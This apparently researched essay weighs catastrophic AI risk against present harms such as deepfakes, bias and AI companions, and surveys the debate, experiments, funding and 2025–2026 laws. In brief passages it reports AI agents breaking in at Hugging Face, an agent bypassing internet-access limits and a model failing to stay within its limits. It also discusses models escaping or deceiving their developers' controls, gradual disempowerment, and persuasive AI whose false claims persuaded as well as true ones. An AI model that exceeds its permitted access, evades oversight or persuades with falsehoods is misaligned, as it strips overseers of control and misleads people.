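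Philosophers disagree about what to do in this position. One rule excludes an option only if another is better at every probability in the range, so the funder may choose either programme. A more cautious rule is to compare the worst cases, which favours preventing deepfakes.

But preventing deepfakes has unknown long-run effects too. Almost anything we do changes which people meet and which children they have, with consequences that last for centuries. If those effects are equally likely to be good or bad, we can ignore them. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that they often don't cancel out. He doubts that anyone who takes the long run seriously can show that preventing malaria is better than granting the wishes of sick children.

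Such deep uncertainty can make it impossible to rank two programmes without changing how the harms themselves rank. Someone can be sure that extinction is worse than a deepfake and still have no idea whether a particular AI policy makes extinction less likely. They would then have more reason to fund research into the policy's effects than to fund the policy itself.

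## Does concern about catastrophe take resources from present harms?

Attention and money are limited, so a gain for one problem may mean a loss for another, an effect known as crowding out. A person can therefore want less talk of extinction while believing that it would be far worse than any number of sexual deepfakes. Many critics of AI companies think that talk of extinction crowds out help for people whom AI already harms. This is a factual claim about newspapers, donors and parliaments, but people on both sides have often argued about it without looking for evidence.

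### The distraction argument

In June 2023, a month after leading AI experts signed the statement on extinction, *Nature*'s editors called for people to stop talking about "AI doomsday". According to Price, they concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and asked for action on actual risks instead. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find two main complaints in the editorial. The first is that talk of all-powerful AI encourages countries to race to build it, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about risks and rules.

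Other critics describe the loss differently. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, Alex Hanna, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender list wrongful arrests, defamation and deepfake pornography among the real dangers of AI. They accuse companies' laboratories of publishing pseudoscience that draws regulators towards imaginary dangers. Jecker and colleagues worry that privacy or algorithmic bias looks trivial beside the end of humanity. Richards and colleagues are more worried about problems outside AI, such as climate change and nuclear war.

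Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, argued in *Unmasking AI* (2023) that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones draws money and lawmakers' attention away from the existing ones. But she doesn't oppose work on deadly AI, and suggests governments start with the ban on autonomous weapons that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants.

AlgorithmWatch makes a more theoretical version of this argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that work on present and future harms could in principle help each other. They think this stops being true once people multiply a small probability of extinction by an almost infinite number of future lives, because the result outweighs any present harm. In their words, "one framework is designed to override the other". They also suspect that such calculations favour dangers that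 are easy to model. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a global threat, but that chain is too complicated to capture neatly in a formula.

This is a fair objection to strong longtermism, but not to every case for reducing catastrophic risk. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument, for example, doesn't depend on benefits to future people.

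### The charge about motives

Some critics add that the distraction is deliberate, or at least convenient. Loi and colleagues point out that a company loses nothing in the near term by worrying about superintelligence. The company keeps its profits if AI stays controllable, and profits no longer matter if AI kills everyone. Meanwhile, safety research makes the company look responsible.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the drive to build AI with general, human-like abilities to a set of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these ideas have roots in twentieth-century eugenics, that racist and ableist attitudes survive among the people building such AI, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps those people avoid accountability. They want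 researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because researchers can design safety tests for those.

According to The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all*, big companies may want regulation because small competitors can't afford to comply. This charge nearly contradicts the claim that companies talk about extinction to escape regulation. OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested that the government license AI developers, and Emad Mostaque, then head of rival Stability AI, called such licences "a kinda moat".

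Different companies could have different motives, or want some rules and not others. But if opposing regulation and requesting it both count as proof of bad faith, no company's behavior could count as evidence against the charge. Swoboda and colleagues also note that tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the dangers of their products. Exaggerating the danger would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened voters tend to demand more regulation.

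Proving why a company warns about extinction wouldn't show whether the warning distracts the public from other problems, since even a sincere warning can do that and a cynical one can go unheeded. It also wouldn't show whether AI is dangerous. Buolamwini does offer a test of sincerity by pointing out that a company afraid of ending humanity could choose not to release the tools it fears. Companies usually answer that a less careful rival would then get ahead, which may be true even though it serves their interests.

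### The complaint in reverse

People who work on catastrophic risk could argue that concern about present harms takes resources from their work. Money spent on making chatbots less biased does little to keep a much more capable system under control, and a politician who has passed a law against deepfakes may feel that they have dealt with AI. Some also complain that disputes about bias have made American politicians suspicious of anything called AI "safety".

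In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) expected both sides to call about equally often for the other to step back. Instead, he found that these calls came "overwhelmingly" from AI ethics, which deals mostly with present harms. From AI safety he found little beyond an occasional snide remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of the field, and comparisons such as Geoffrey Hinton's. Hinton said that being replaced by a more intelligent species of machine was a more serious threat than bias, but added that people need to confront bias urgently.

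Häggström, a mathematician whose sympathies are mostly with AI safety, based this on his reading and conversations, not a systematic count. The difference also doesn't show which side is right, because people who think their field is losing money and influence have more reason to complain than people who think theirs is gaining.

### Fixed pools and growing ones

Häggström explains that concern about catastrophe could either reduce or increase attention to present harms. Suppose catastrophic risk gets 20 units of attention and present harms get 80. If the total is fixed at 100 and catastrophic risk rises to 50, present harms fall to 50. But frightening headlines might also attract people who had never thought about AI. If the total grew to 140, catastrophic risk could get 50 units and present harms 90, which is 10 more than before.

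The economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in 2021 that society should recognise AI's present costs and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". The blogger Scott Alexander criticised this line in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, and some readers defended Acemoglu by saying that public interest in AI is limited. In *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, Alexander tried to work out when people really believe there is a fixed total of concern. He agreed that the readers' defence might make sense, then applied the same reasoning to other issues. He asked whether we should stop worrying about nuclear war and worry about the civil war in Ethiopia instead, or forget pandemic preparedness because people are dying of pneumonia now.

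Alexander thought hardly anyone would say such things. He suspected that people tell others to drop a concern mainly when they already consider it worthless.

Alexander was wrong that nobody argues like this. In early 2020, several articles told readers to worry about flu instead of the new coronavirus, which was terrible advice. The argument can also be sensible when one person controls one budget, such as a donor choosing between two charities. But his suspicion fits the AI debate quite well. A person who thinks the risk of extinction is zero will see every hour spent on it as wasted, even if none of those hours would have gone to helping victims of deepfakes.

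In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises. Guests who disagreed about extinction mostly differed in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether people could recover from a failure. Disagreements about AI and human relationships depended more on values and definitions, such as whether comfort from an artificial partner counts as real connection. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but the results suggest that better evidence about the risk would do more to settle the disagreement over extinction than further accusations that it distracts from present harms.

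### Testing the argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument from newspaper articles and blog posts. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects, and if it has them, it distracts people from present harms. They asked three questions about each effect. One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

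| Alleged effect of talk about extinction | Does it happen? | Is the talk the cause? | Would it distract from present harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since investors can fund work on both |
| Executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Partly: academics and campaigners are prominent too | Probably not; executives already had money and power | Self-regulation could, but companies in many industries ask for it |
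| Companies steer debate towards the future | Limited evidence | Companies seem to rely on other tactics, such as restrictive agreements with staff | To some extent, if they also play down present harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Mostly not | California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk but signed several on deepfakes | In principle |

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. This is persuasive against the claim that talk of extinction *caused* the AI boom, but weaker elsewhere. Examples of politicians dealing with deepfakes don't rule out that they would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction. A governor who signs five bills in a year, for instance, might otherwise have signed eight.

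Swoboda and colleagues also grant that some trade-offs are real. A developer worried about bias might spend money on removing offensive material from training data, while one worried about losing control of AI might consider that a waste. So their analysis puts the burden of proof back on the critics, but only measurement could show whether concern about catastrophe takes resources from present harms.

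### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on the question. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through the survey website Prolific for three studies between February and June 2024. The first study had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

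In each study, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human survival. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started with real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the items would differ in subject but not in tone.

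Participants then rated catastrophic risks, immediate harms and benefits on up to three measures:

- capability, or how likely AI is to cause the harm or be capable of causing it;
- likelihood, or how likely the harm is within ten years;
- impact, or how significant the harm would be if it happened.

As intended, the headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third on a scale from 1 to 5. If the distraction argument were right, they should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many comparisons in the studies. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

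| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly more than chance. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in the second study. Jecker and colleagues would predict this fall, since it suggests that people who had just read about the end of humanity saw bias as less serious.

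The fall did not reappear in the larger third study. Its figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as big as 0.42 is unlikely among Americans. But half of the participants in the second study were British, and the third study included no Britons. The second study also asked each person about one harm of each kind, while the third asked about all of them, which may have changed how people compared the harms. The contrast effect is therefore doubtful but still possible.

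In every group, people rated immediate harms above catastrophic ones for capability and likelihood, but rated the two about equally for impact. The equal impact ratings are odd because one of the catastrophic harms is extinction, but a scale that stops at 10 may partly explain them.

These experiments are limited as a test of crowding out because a participant can give every harm a 10. A voter who is equally worried about bias and extinction may still write only one letter to a politician. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the studies, including a ranking and a petition for responsible AI, but their main test of the distraction argument relies on the ratings in the table.

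Participants also saw five headlines once and answered soon afterwards. Years of daily coverage, or a change in what editors publish, could have a different effect. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present problems, which is a more careful claim than the paper's title makes.

A smaller experiment had a similar result. According to Häggström, Friedrich found in 2023 that people who had first read about AI safety gave *more* support to work on AI ethics. Worry about one danger from AI seems to make people slightly more suspicious of AI in general. There is no good evidence that people have a fixed amount of concern about AI to divide among its dangers.

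### Press coverage and searches

A newspaper has only one front page, so a story about extinction displaces another story that day. But over a year, editors can give AI more space by cutting back on other subjects, which may have nothing to do with technology.

In 2023, GPT-4 and two open letters on the dangers of AI caused a surge of interest in extinction. Grunewald looked for signs that this had crowded out attention to present harms, comparing Google searches, social media followers, grants and new policies before and after the surge. People searched for "algorithmic bias", and for critics such as Gebru and Buolamwini, about as often as before or more often. Several critics gained followers faster than before.

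He also estimated how these searches moved with searches about extinction, controlling for overall interest in AI. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3 standard deviations and interest in copyright fell by about 0.3. Most of the other links were indistinguishable from zero. Copyright is a much broader subject than AI, so the fall may mean little.

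This was useful early evidence, but it covers less than a year and can't show what would have happened without the surge. Häggström thinks it clearly suggests a net gain for AI ethics during 2023, but accepts that too much else was happening to identify the cause. ChatGPT alone could have increased interest in every AI danger.

Later events also count against a strong version of the distraction argument. The press gave heavy coverage to suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025 and to Grok's sexualised images in January 2026, more than two years after the statement on extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, so those messages can hardly have used up the public's attention.

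Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018) that most articles about advanced AI were alarmist pieces full of Terminators, which led researchers to dismiss the real arguments. She would have been happy for journalists to stop writing about superintelligence and cover current systems instead.

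### Money and researchers

Krakovna thought money was a different matter. Much of the funding for research on advanced AI came from donors such as Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, a large American funder with roots in effective altruism. She thought these donors would be unlikely to pay for work unrelated to advanced AI, so their grants took nothing from work on present harms. She described the funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much".

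Loi and colleagues see the same donors as part of the problem, and report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. But that total can't show that AI safety crowded out work on AI's present harms. Open Philanthropy also funded work on global health and farm animals, so without AI safety the money might have gone to malaria nets or better conditions for hens.

Funders interested in present harms have also increased their spending. In November 2023, after extinction had made headlines that year, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI and the public interest. In October 2025 a coalition including several of them announced $500 million over five years for a programme called Humanity AI. The foundations might have given more if nobody had worried about extinction, or less, since general fear of AI may have prompted them to act.

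The two kinds of work do compete for money when one organisation funds both. A government research agency with a fixed budget for AI safety has to choose between projects, and so does the safety team at an AI company. Loi and colleagues say that research on existential risk takes up much of the funding for alignment, which can leave little for studying how AI manipulates users' emotions. For somebody worried about AI companions, that is a more serious complaint than the size of Open Philanthropy's grants.

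Researchers can't spend the same hours on two projects, and although extra money can train more researchers, that takes years. Krakovna thought in 2018 that few people had left work on present harms for work on advanced AI, and that the two attracted different people. Someone who cares most about social justice will probably choose to work on algorithmic bias over superintelligence. Her field was tiny then and has grown a lot since, so her observation is out of date, and there seems to be no good count of people who have switched.

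Some research is useful for addressing both present harms and catastrophic risks. Krakovna's examples were interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside an AI system, and work on inputs designed to fool one. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that present and catastrophic harms share some root causes. If so, addressing those causes would not take resources from either problem.

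### Lawmakers' time

Legislative time is the resource closest to being fixed. The US Senate can't spend the same hour debating two bills, and committees have few staff who understand AI. Time at international meetings is also limited. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness.

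The summit's organisers said that other national and international bodies were already dealing with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable and compare it to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution to others. The comparison works only if those other bodies are in fact dealing with present harms. A country that sends its few AI specialists to the summit may have nobody left to work on discrimination at home.

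Loi and colleagues also worry about who advises lawmakers. In 2022, a fellowship scheme funded by Open Philanthropy placed a specialist in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy through a series of forums. The placement gave people connected with effective altruism access to an important office, but it doesn't establish which subjects they raised there or whether victims of present harms were heard less as a result.

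*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and reaches a similar view. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are evidence against the idea that concern about catastrophe distracts individuals from present harms, but they don't show how it affects funding, expertise or institutions' agendas. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms harder to see.

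Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and a prominent critic of AI hype, used to make the distraction argument. In April 2025 he said publicly that he had been wrong, both about individual opinions and about the coalitions that lobby governments. He thought the two camps had often benefited from each other despite their reluctance to cooperate, beginning with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias and fraud as well as dangers from the most powerful models.

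A single order or law can cover both kinds of harm, so legislators with limited time don't necessarily have to choose between them. Crowding out is most likely when catastrophe and present harms need separate bills and the same committee has time for only one. Researchers could test for it by checking committee calendars to see which subjects lost hearings when catastrophic risk gained them. Some of the lost hearings might have been on farming or transport rather than on present harms from AI.

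## Which harms have lawmakers and companies acted on?

Lawmakers have acted far more often on sexual deepfakes and AI companions than on catastrophic risk, and they have done almost nothing about adult sex robots. Passing a law takes committee time and often angers someone, so laws are better evidence of priorities than speeches or polls. But lawmakers favour bills that are popular or easy to pass, so a harm can get many laws without anyone thinking it is the most serious.

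### Sex dolls and robots

The American bills that name sex robots concern robots that look like children. In 2017 members of Congress introduced the CREEPER Act (Curbing Realistic Exploitative Electronic Pedophilic Robots) to ban importing or transporting child sex dolls. The House of Representatives approved it, according to The Daily Wire's *‘CREEPER ACT’*, but it stalled in the Senate. A second version would also ban selling or owning the dolls. ProPublica's *H.R.73* (2021) lists five similar bills from other congresses, and none has become law. The latest bill was introduced in February 2025 and went to a House committee the same day. Congress Docket's *CREEPER Act 2.0* (2025) showed no further progress by June 2026.

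States have done slightly more. Florida, Tennessee and Kentucky had already banned child sex dolls when Rep. Buchanan's office announced the second version of the federal bill, and a few other states have followed. No American law seems to target sex robots that look like adults, which Richardson campaigned against.

### Sexual deepfakes

Congress did pass a law on sexual deepfakes. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, after the House approved it by 409 votes to 2. The act made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. According to the FTC (2026), the federal agency that enforces this part of the act, websites and apps that host users' posts have also had to remove such images, and any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request since 19 May 2026. Platforms that fail to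 comply face a penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

The European Union went further and banned some of the tools themselves. From 2 December 2026, its AI Act prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that a provider can break the ban even if its system has another purpose, as long as such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result. The ban can therefore cover a general image generator as well as a "nudifier" app.

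The EU acted unusually quickly. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal contained no such ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. National governments added one in March 2026, two months after Grok flooded X with sexualised images, and the European Parliament proposed its own version at about the same time. The law came into force on 27 July.

### AI companions

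California and New York passed the first American laws on AI companions in 2025. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise think it is human. Companies must also have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and must take steps to keep sexually explicit material away from children. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

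Other states soon copied them. By 1 July 2026, legislators had introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and enacted 14, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026). Republicans controlled eight of the states that passed these or similar laws, and Democrats six. In September California added a requirement for independent audits of how well companion chatbots protect children.

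New York then passed a much stricter law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. When a user is under 18, a chatbot may not claim to have feelings, pose as a friend or romantic partner, flatter the user or encourage secrecy. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) says the law covers many ordinary chatbots as well as products sold as companions. Penalties reach $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to delete AI models trained on data it collected unlawfully, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*.

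China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft from December 2025 would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a human take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide.

### Catastrophic risk

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the developers of these models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise safety concerns. An official analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53's approach as "very light-touch".

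New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also makes large developers pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires such audits of these developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California requires independent audits of companion chatbots but not of the most powerful AI models.

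The RAISE Act's definition of catastrophe includes harms far smaller than human extinction. The amended text from the New York State Senate covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The AI model must have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

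The act doesn't forbid companies from releasing a model that could cause such an incident. The state can fine a large developer for failing to publish the required documents, making misleading statements, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety plan. A company could therefore follow a weak safety plan and stay within the law.

The rules on reporting incidents are narrow too. Even if the RAISE Act had been in force in July 2026, OpenAI might not have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in injured no one and fell far short of the threshold for a catastrophe. OpenAI would have had to report it if the agents had deceived the company to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But the Act exempts tests designed to provoke such deception, so lawyers could argue about whether the break-in qualified.

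Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including loss of control and help with biological weapons. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

The American federal government has relied more on promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, which no court can enforce. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the executives as endorsing self-regulation over government oversight. But Babwah Brennen reports that the administration has restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national security grounds, so its policy is stricter than the accord alone.

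### What companies did themselves

Companies have mainly restricted children's access to sexual content and AI companions. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, about a year after Megan Garcia sued the company. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026. X restricted Grok's image editing the same month. Companies have been less consistent about adults. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would soon allow erotica for age-verified adults, but OpenAI postponed the change.

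Companies also slowed some of their most advanced work in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September another agent bypassed limits on its internet access, and OpenAI paused more work on its most capable models. It also reportedly shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

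These pauses were probably a bigger sacrifice for the companies than restricting teenagers was. Character.AI said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, whereas OpenAI held back a flagship product while competing with rivals. But a company can end a voluntary pause at any time. The pauses also followed embarrassing failures in the companies' own systems, so concern about lawsuits and reputation may have mattered as much as concern about catastrophe.

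### Comparing the measures

The table shows how long each measure took, counted from the most obvious event or warning before it to the date it was signed or came into force. The starting point is a judgement, especially for catastrophic risk, because no catastrophe has happened.

| Measure | Binding? | Maximum penalty for a company | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Yes | $53,088 per violation | 16 months after the Taylor Swift deepfakes |
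| EU ban on intimate images | Yes | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 7 months after the Grok images |
| New York's chatbot law for minors | Yes, from January 2027 | $25,000 per violation, and deletion of some models | 14 months after the Raine lawsuit |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | $1 million per violation | 28 months after the statement on extinction |
| RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 31 months after the statement on extinction |
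| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 37 months after the statement on extinction |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 20 months after ChatGPT's release |
| White House accord | No | None | 11 weeks after the Hugging Face break-in |

American fines for endangering many lives are small. The stricter duties in New York and Illinois apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. A platform that ignored 19 valid requests to remove intimate images could owe more under the Take It Down Act than a developer would for its first violation of the RAISE Act.

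The gap is even wider in the number of laws. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the tracking service MultiState.ai, counted 144 state laws on AI in 2025. Of these, 67 dealt with deepfakes and only two were safety laws for the most advanced models (SB 53 and the RAISE Act). Fewer than 67 were about sexual deepfakes, because deepfake laws also cover faked political adverts and other non-sexual material. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 AI laws for the same year, so the total depends on what people count as an AI law.

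The ratio of 67 to two exaggerates the difference in effort. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and most of them are in California or do business there, so one Californian law can affect nearly the whole industry. A state's criminal law on deepfakes mainly protects people in that state, so each state may need its own. A short amendment that adds "AI-generated" to an existing offence also counts as one law, as the RAISE Act does.

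A count of laws also leaves out money and staff. New York has raised $55 million for a centre that will independently evaluate advanced AI, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The state attorney general's new AI unit will enforce the RAISE Act, the chatbot law and the ban on sharing intimate images without consent. The statutes don't show which of these will get most of the unit's time.

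The count also doesn't show whether the laws work. To find out whether the Take It Down Act helps, researchers would need to know how many images platforms remove and how many reappear elsewhere. Showing that the RAISE Act had prevented a catastrophe would be even harder, because there might not have been one without the law.

### Does salience explain the pattern?

The timing suggests that publicity mattered. European governments added their ban soon after the Grok scandal, and laws on AI companions spread after parents blamed chatbots for their children's deaths.

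Algorithmic discrimination is a better test because it is a present harm that gets less attention. It has documented victims, but Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" in 2026 of broad state protections against it, and Colorado greatly narrowed its law. The same EU law that banned AI-generated intimate images also postponed rules for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, until December 2027 or later, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. So lawmakers have not simply prioritized present harms over future ones.

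Sex robots are the main exception, since they have had plenty of publicity but almost no legislation. Publicity may lead to laws only when victims can testify or parents can lobby.

Federal politics may also have pushed states towards protecting children. In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome", but he listed child safety among subjects federal law should leave to the states. Babwah Brennen thinks this may have influenced which laws states passed, although child safety would probably have attracted attention anyway. By July 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws that year, compared with 39 by the same point in 2025.

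### Are some harms easier to legislate against?

The Take It Down Act is easy to enforce. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down* explains that the FTC can check whether a platform has published the required notice, and that a single complaint can prove a violation if it shows a valid request and an image that is still online. Inspectors cannot measure how close an AI model is to escaping control.

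This helps explain why the American laws on catastrophic risk mostly require documents, since an official can easily check whether a company has published a safety plan. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that regulation should start with transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but it doesn't explain why the fines for failing to disclose are so low.

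How easy a law is to apply does little to explain which bills pass. New York legislators passed the state's chatbot law even though it is hard to apply. Somebody has to decide when friendliness becomes flattery, and Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories were broad or undefined. Congress has never banned child sex dolls, which are physical objects and much easier to define.

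### Did the industry block stronger laws?

Opposition from technology companies seems to have weakened the laws on catastrophic risk. The maximum fine in SB 53 fell from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Earlier versions of the RAISE Act had fines starting at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, about ten times the final amounts. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul proposed scaling back the bill after the industry lobbied against it. She may also have wanted to match California's law, so lobbying might not explain the whole reduction.

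Opposition weakened once the milder model was established. OpenAI had opposed similar bills but endorsed the one in Illinois, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. Anthropic also supported it. The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. Large companies may have decided that they could accept these rules, particularly if several states adopted nearly the same ones.

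There is less sign that the industry weakened New York's chatbot law for minors. Atkins (2026) reports in *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* that Hochul signed it while campaigning for re-election, and that business groups then criticised it as unconstitutionally vague. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, objects more generally to broad and inconsistent state laws and wants a national approach, according to its press release *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026).

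The CREEPER bills may have failed because legislators spent their time on other bills. Industry opposition probably doesn't explain the failure, since hardly any American company would publicly defend child sex dolls. Even in the states, only 144 of the 1,208 AI bills introduced in 2025 became law, so most bills fail whether or not a powerful industry opposes them.

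## What is lost if only one kind of harm is treated as a priority?

Most new AI laws deal with either present harms or catastrophic risk. But some researchers think the two are connected, because present harms could gradually add up to a catastrophe. If they are right, a society that ignored present harms would also be ignoring one of the ways it could lose control of its future.

### From AI companions to a loss of influence

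*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control without any AI system rebelling. Governments and companies serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy but also, less obviously, because these institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. About 60 per cent of America's GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies' profits and would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

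AI companions matter to the argument because they affect culture. Few people can get unlimited affection and patience from other humans, so Kulveit and colleagues expect many to turn to AI for friendship, romance, advice and news. People would then have less influence over each other's beliefs. The following path from companions to disempowerment is an inference from their argument, and the evidence for it gets weaker with each step.

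| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People come to trust AI companions | Fairly good: many users describe a supportive companion |
| Companions change what people believe | Strong for AI that people have just met, but untested for companions |
| Those beliefs change how people vote | Some evidence that AI can shift voters' preferences, none that companions have swung an election |
| Voters let governments and companies hand more decisions to AI | An argument about incentives |
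| People lose too much influence to take the decisions back | An argument that other researchers dispute |

The evidence on beliefs comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The debaters included four world champions and had spent about eight hours on paid research.

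A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children persuaded people to give the charity about 7p more of a £1 bonus than a control group gave. AI persuaded people to give 21p more.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It produced about 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters given eight hours of extra coaching. Groups of persuaders that made more factual claims tended to change more minds, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

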